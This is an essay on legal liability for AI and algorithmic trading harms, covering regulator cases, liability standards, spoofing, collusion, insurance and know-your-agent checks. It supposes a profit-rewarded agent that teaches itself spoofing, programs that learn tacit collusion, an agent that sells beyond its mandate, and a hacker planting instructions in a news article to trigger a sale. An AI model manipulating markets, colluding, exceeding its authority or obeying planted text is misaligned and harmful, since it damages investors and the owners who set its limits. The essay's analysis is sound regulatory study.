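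A regulator has already used the regime to fine a manager who relied on a supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, built and run by a company in the same banking group, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised this supplier properly. TSB itself had paid a much larger fine of £48.65 million, but a personal penalty can also end a manager's career.

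The same test could apply to a manager who relies only on the vendor's assurances when letting a language model trade. It is less useful when several firms are involved. The manager at Norvale's data service is responsible for extracting the right number, and the manager at the trading firm is responsible for the size of its orders. Neither manager's statement of responsibilities is likely to cover whether the two companies define earnings in the same way. Each firm could close part of this gap by naming someone who must approve every new data feed and record what guarantees come with it.

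### Yadav's argument

In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), the law professor Yesha Yadav argued that the usual legal standards fit algorithmic trading badly. Programmers must write instructions in advance for conditions they can't fully foresee, and their programs then react to other programs within fractions of a second, so some errors are normal even at careful firms.

Each liability standard has a problem when harm passes through several systems. A rule based on intent doesn't cover harm that nobody intended. A negligence rule depends on what a reasonable firm would have done, which is hard to say if reasonable firms also make such errors and can't predict how far the effects will spread. Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, avoids the questions of intent and reasonable care. But one small error could then lead to claims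 that would bankrupt the firm, and the fear of such claims could drive away useful traders.

Some of Yadav's argument is less true than it was in 2016. The British regulators could show that Citigroup had been careless in 2022 because they had detailed standards to compare its controls with. The Vinci case shows that a negligence-like rule can work when a profession agrees on a basic check. The argument remains much stronger for harm that arises between firms.

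A Singapore case shows how hard it can be to apply ideas such as knowledge to programs. In April 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine failed to update passwords in its own software, which then stopped receiving prices from other markets, and the order book emptied. A trading firm called B2C2 had programmed its algorithm to offer ether at 10 bitcoin if it lacked market data. Quoine's system made some customers buy at about that price, roughly 250 times the normal one. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on an obvious mistake.

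One issue in the dispute was whether B2C2 had known of the mistake. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal decided this by looking at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the algorithm until the trades took place. He had not foreseen that anyone would trade under such a mistake, so Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it offers little help with an agent that learned its strategy, because the developer may never have thought of that strategy.

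### Manipulation and collusion that nobody intended

American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. For example, a trader who wants to buy cheaply can post large offers to sell, which make the price fall, and withdraw them after buying. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first trader criminally convicted of spoofing. The programmer who wrote his software testified at the trial that Coscia had asked for it to act like a decoy.

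Now suppose that a firm rewards an agent only for profit, and the agent discovers the same trick without anyone asking it to place decoy orders. Its many cancelled orders prove little, because honest market makers also cancel most of theirs. An American prosecutor would struggle to show intent, at least until the firm received an alert about what its agent was doing. If the firm then let the agent continue, that decision would be evidence of recklessness or worse.

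Yadav's criticism applies less to European law on manipulation than to American law, because the Market Abuse Regulation also covers orders that give a false signal about supply or demand, whether or not anyone intended it. A regulator could act on the effect of the orders and consider the firm's carelessness when setting the fine.

Collusion is harder to address under both American and European law. Competition law in both places generally prohibits agreements and other deliberate coordination, but a company may lawfully adapt to what its rivals do. Trading programs that learn to limit their trades without exchanging messages have made no agreement, and no law obliges an investor to buy more shares.

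Strict liability does not solve this either, because a court would still need a lawful level of trading to measure the harm against. A regulator could instead ban certain design choices, such as training rival firms' programs together or rewarding a program for its rivals' profits. Firms could follow such a rule, but two programs trained separately might still learn to collude. If tests showed that profits stayed above the competitive level, a supervisor could also order firms to change their programs without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

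### Dividing the harm from a feedback loop

Even if every seller in a crash had to pay, a court would have to decide how much each one owed. In the simple model of the feedback loop, an initial fall of 2% ends at 10% when g, the further selling pressure that each fall creates, is 0.8. Suppose that eight equal groups of algorithms each contribute 0.1 to g. Without any one of them, g would be 0.7 and the fall would end at

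2% / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 6.7%.

Each group could therefore have prevented about 3.3 percentage points of the fall by staying out. Across the eight groups, that adds up to almost 27 points, but the feedback added only 8. If a court made every group pay for all the harm it could have prevented, together they would pay more than three times the damage. If the court split the 8 points equally, each group would pay for one point, less than a third of what its own restraint would have saved. No division of the 8 points gives every group the full incentive to hold back.

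The size of the damage is also disputable. An investor who sold Norvale at $48.00 lost money, but whoever bought those shares gained when the price recovered. The market as a whole lost less than the sum of the sellers' claims, through effects such as wider price gaps and lost confidence. Strict liability for every seller's loss would therefore charge firms more than the overall harm, while the buyers kept their gains.

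### What each remedy would encourage

One way to choose among the remedies is to ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, a test associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. The test suggests that Bloomberg should have checked the Vinci release, since one visit to a website would have replaced separate checks by everyone who received the headlines. In the Norvale case, the data service could have labelled $0.42 as an official figure that includes one-off costs, and the trading firm could have refused to compare it with an adjusted forecast.

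| Remedy | What it would encourage | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the firm that runs an algorithm | Smaller positions, and no trading in situations the firm cannot control | Trading firms, and investors if market makers withdraw |
| Compulsory insurance | Better controls, if insurers can measure them | Firms through premiums, most heavily small ones |
| A compensation fund | Quick payment without proof of fault, but little extra care | All contributors, careful and careless |
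| Duties on data vendors and model developers | Clear labels, tested updates and prompt corrections | Suppliers, then their customers through higher prices |
| Registration of agents | Agents that investigators can trace | Brokers, agents' owners and the regulator |

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 million claim. The insurer will pay an average of $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will rarely pay more than $30 million in a year. If all the firms use the same faulty model and fail together, the average is unchanged, but each year there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill. An insurer would have to hold much more capital, exclude such events, or charge more to firms that use the most popular model. The last option would at least give firms a reason to choose a different model.

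A compensation fund could pay small investors after an event for which nobody was clearly at fault. It could also encourage care by basing each firm's contributions on its near misses, though firms would then have a reason not to report them. The fund would need a narrow definition of a covered event to avoid insuring ordinary investment losses.

Fletcher and Le (2022), in *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, favour focusing on human developers and the data that AI systems use, and warn against relying on the industry to regulate itself. They use "AI accountability" to mean that developers or the firms that deploy AI answer for its effects, because AI has no legal standing. They leave open whether injured third parties should be able to sue.

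A general duty on developers could easily go too far. A company that sells a language model for office work cannot foresee every trade based on it, and a research service that charges $30 a month could not survive a claim for millions. Narrower duties seem more reasonable, such as stating what a score measures, announcing model updates in advance and linking each correction to the original message. The supplier would then answer for breaching these duties, and the trading firm for how it used the output.

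The EU's new product liability rules won't cover a trading loss on its own. From 9 December 2026, they treat software as a product, so its maker can be liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, but only if the defect causes injury, property damage or loss of data. The European Commission has also withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI.

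Registration can apply to people as well as programs. Since 2017, FINRA has required the people at its member firms who are mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms to pass an exam and register. The CFTC, which regulates futures, had proposed going further in 2015 by registering more automated traders and giving officials access to their source code. Firms objected that the code was a trade secret, and the agency dropped the plan in 2020. A register of agents would need less sensitive information, such as the owner and the model version, but registering an agent does not limit the damage it can do.

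The most workable combination is probably to keep the trading firm responsible for its orders, give suppliers a few specific duties, and use a modest fund to compensate small investors when no one is at fault. Strict liability makes more sense for harm that clearly comes from one firm, such as losses from thousands of mistaken orders, than for a firm's share of a crash.

### What regulators have left open

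In October 2026, CFTC chair Michael Selig raised questions about developers, rogue agents and "know-your-agent" checks. Such checks resemble the know-your-customer rules that make banks establish who their clients are. Before accepting an order, a broker might have to check a mandate of the kind Mills recommends for consumers' agents.

Such checks could also help decide who pays when an agent exceeds its authority, for example by selling more shares than its customer allowed. If the broker had the limit on file and failed to enforce it, the broker should answer for the excess. If the limit existed only in the customer's instructions to the model, the broker could not have enforced it, and the dispute is between the customer and the developer. If a hacker caused the sale by planting instructions in a news article, the hacker would be the most obvious person to blame but might never be found,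 like the forger in the Vinci case.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, has set out 12 practices on AI. Its recommendations have no legal force, so they do not determine who must compensate whom. Judges could still come to treat them as evidence of what a careful firm does, as the French judges did with the journalists' charters.

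In its November record, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considers companies that supply AI to many financial firms. Britain's regime for critical third parties lets regulators set requirements for suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The committee says this regime would only partially address some of the risks from frontier AI, and that the authorities will continue to assess the danger AI providers pose to the whole system. It also welcomes a common format, due on 18 March 2027, in which firms will report the outside suppliers they depend on most. These reports should help regulators find suppliers that many firms share, but in its discussion of frontier AI the committee does not say who should bear the losses if one of them fails.
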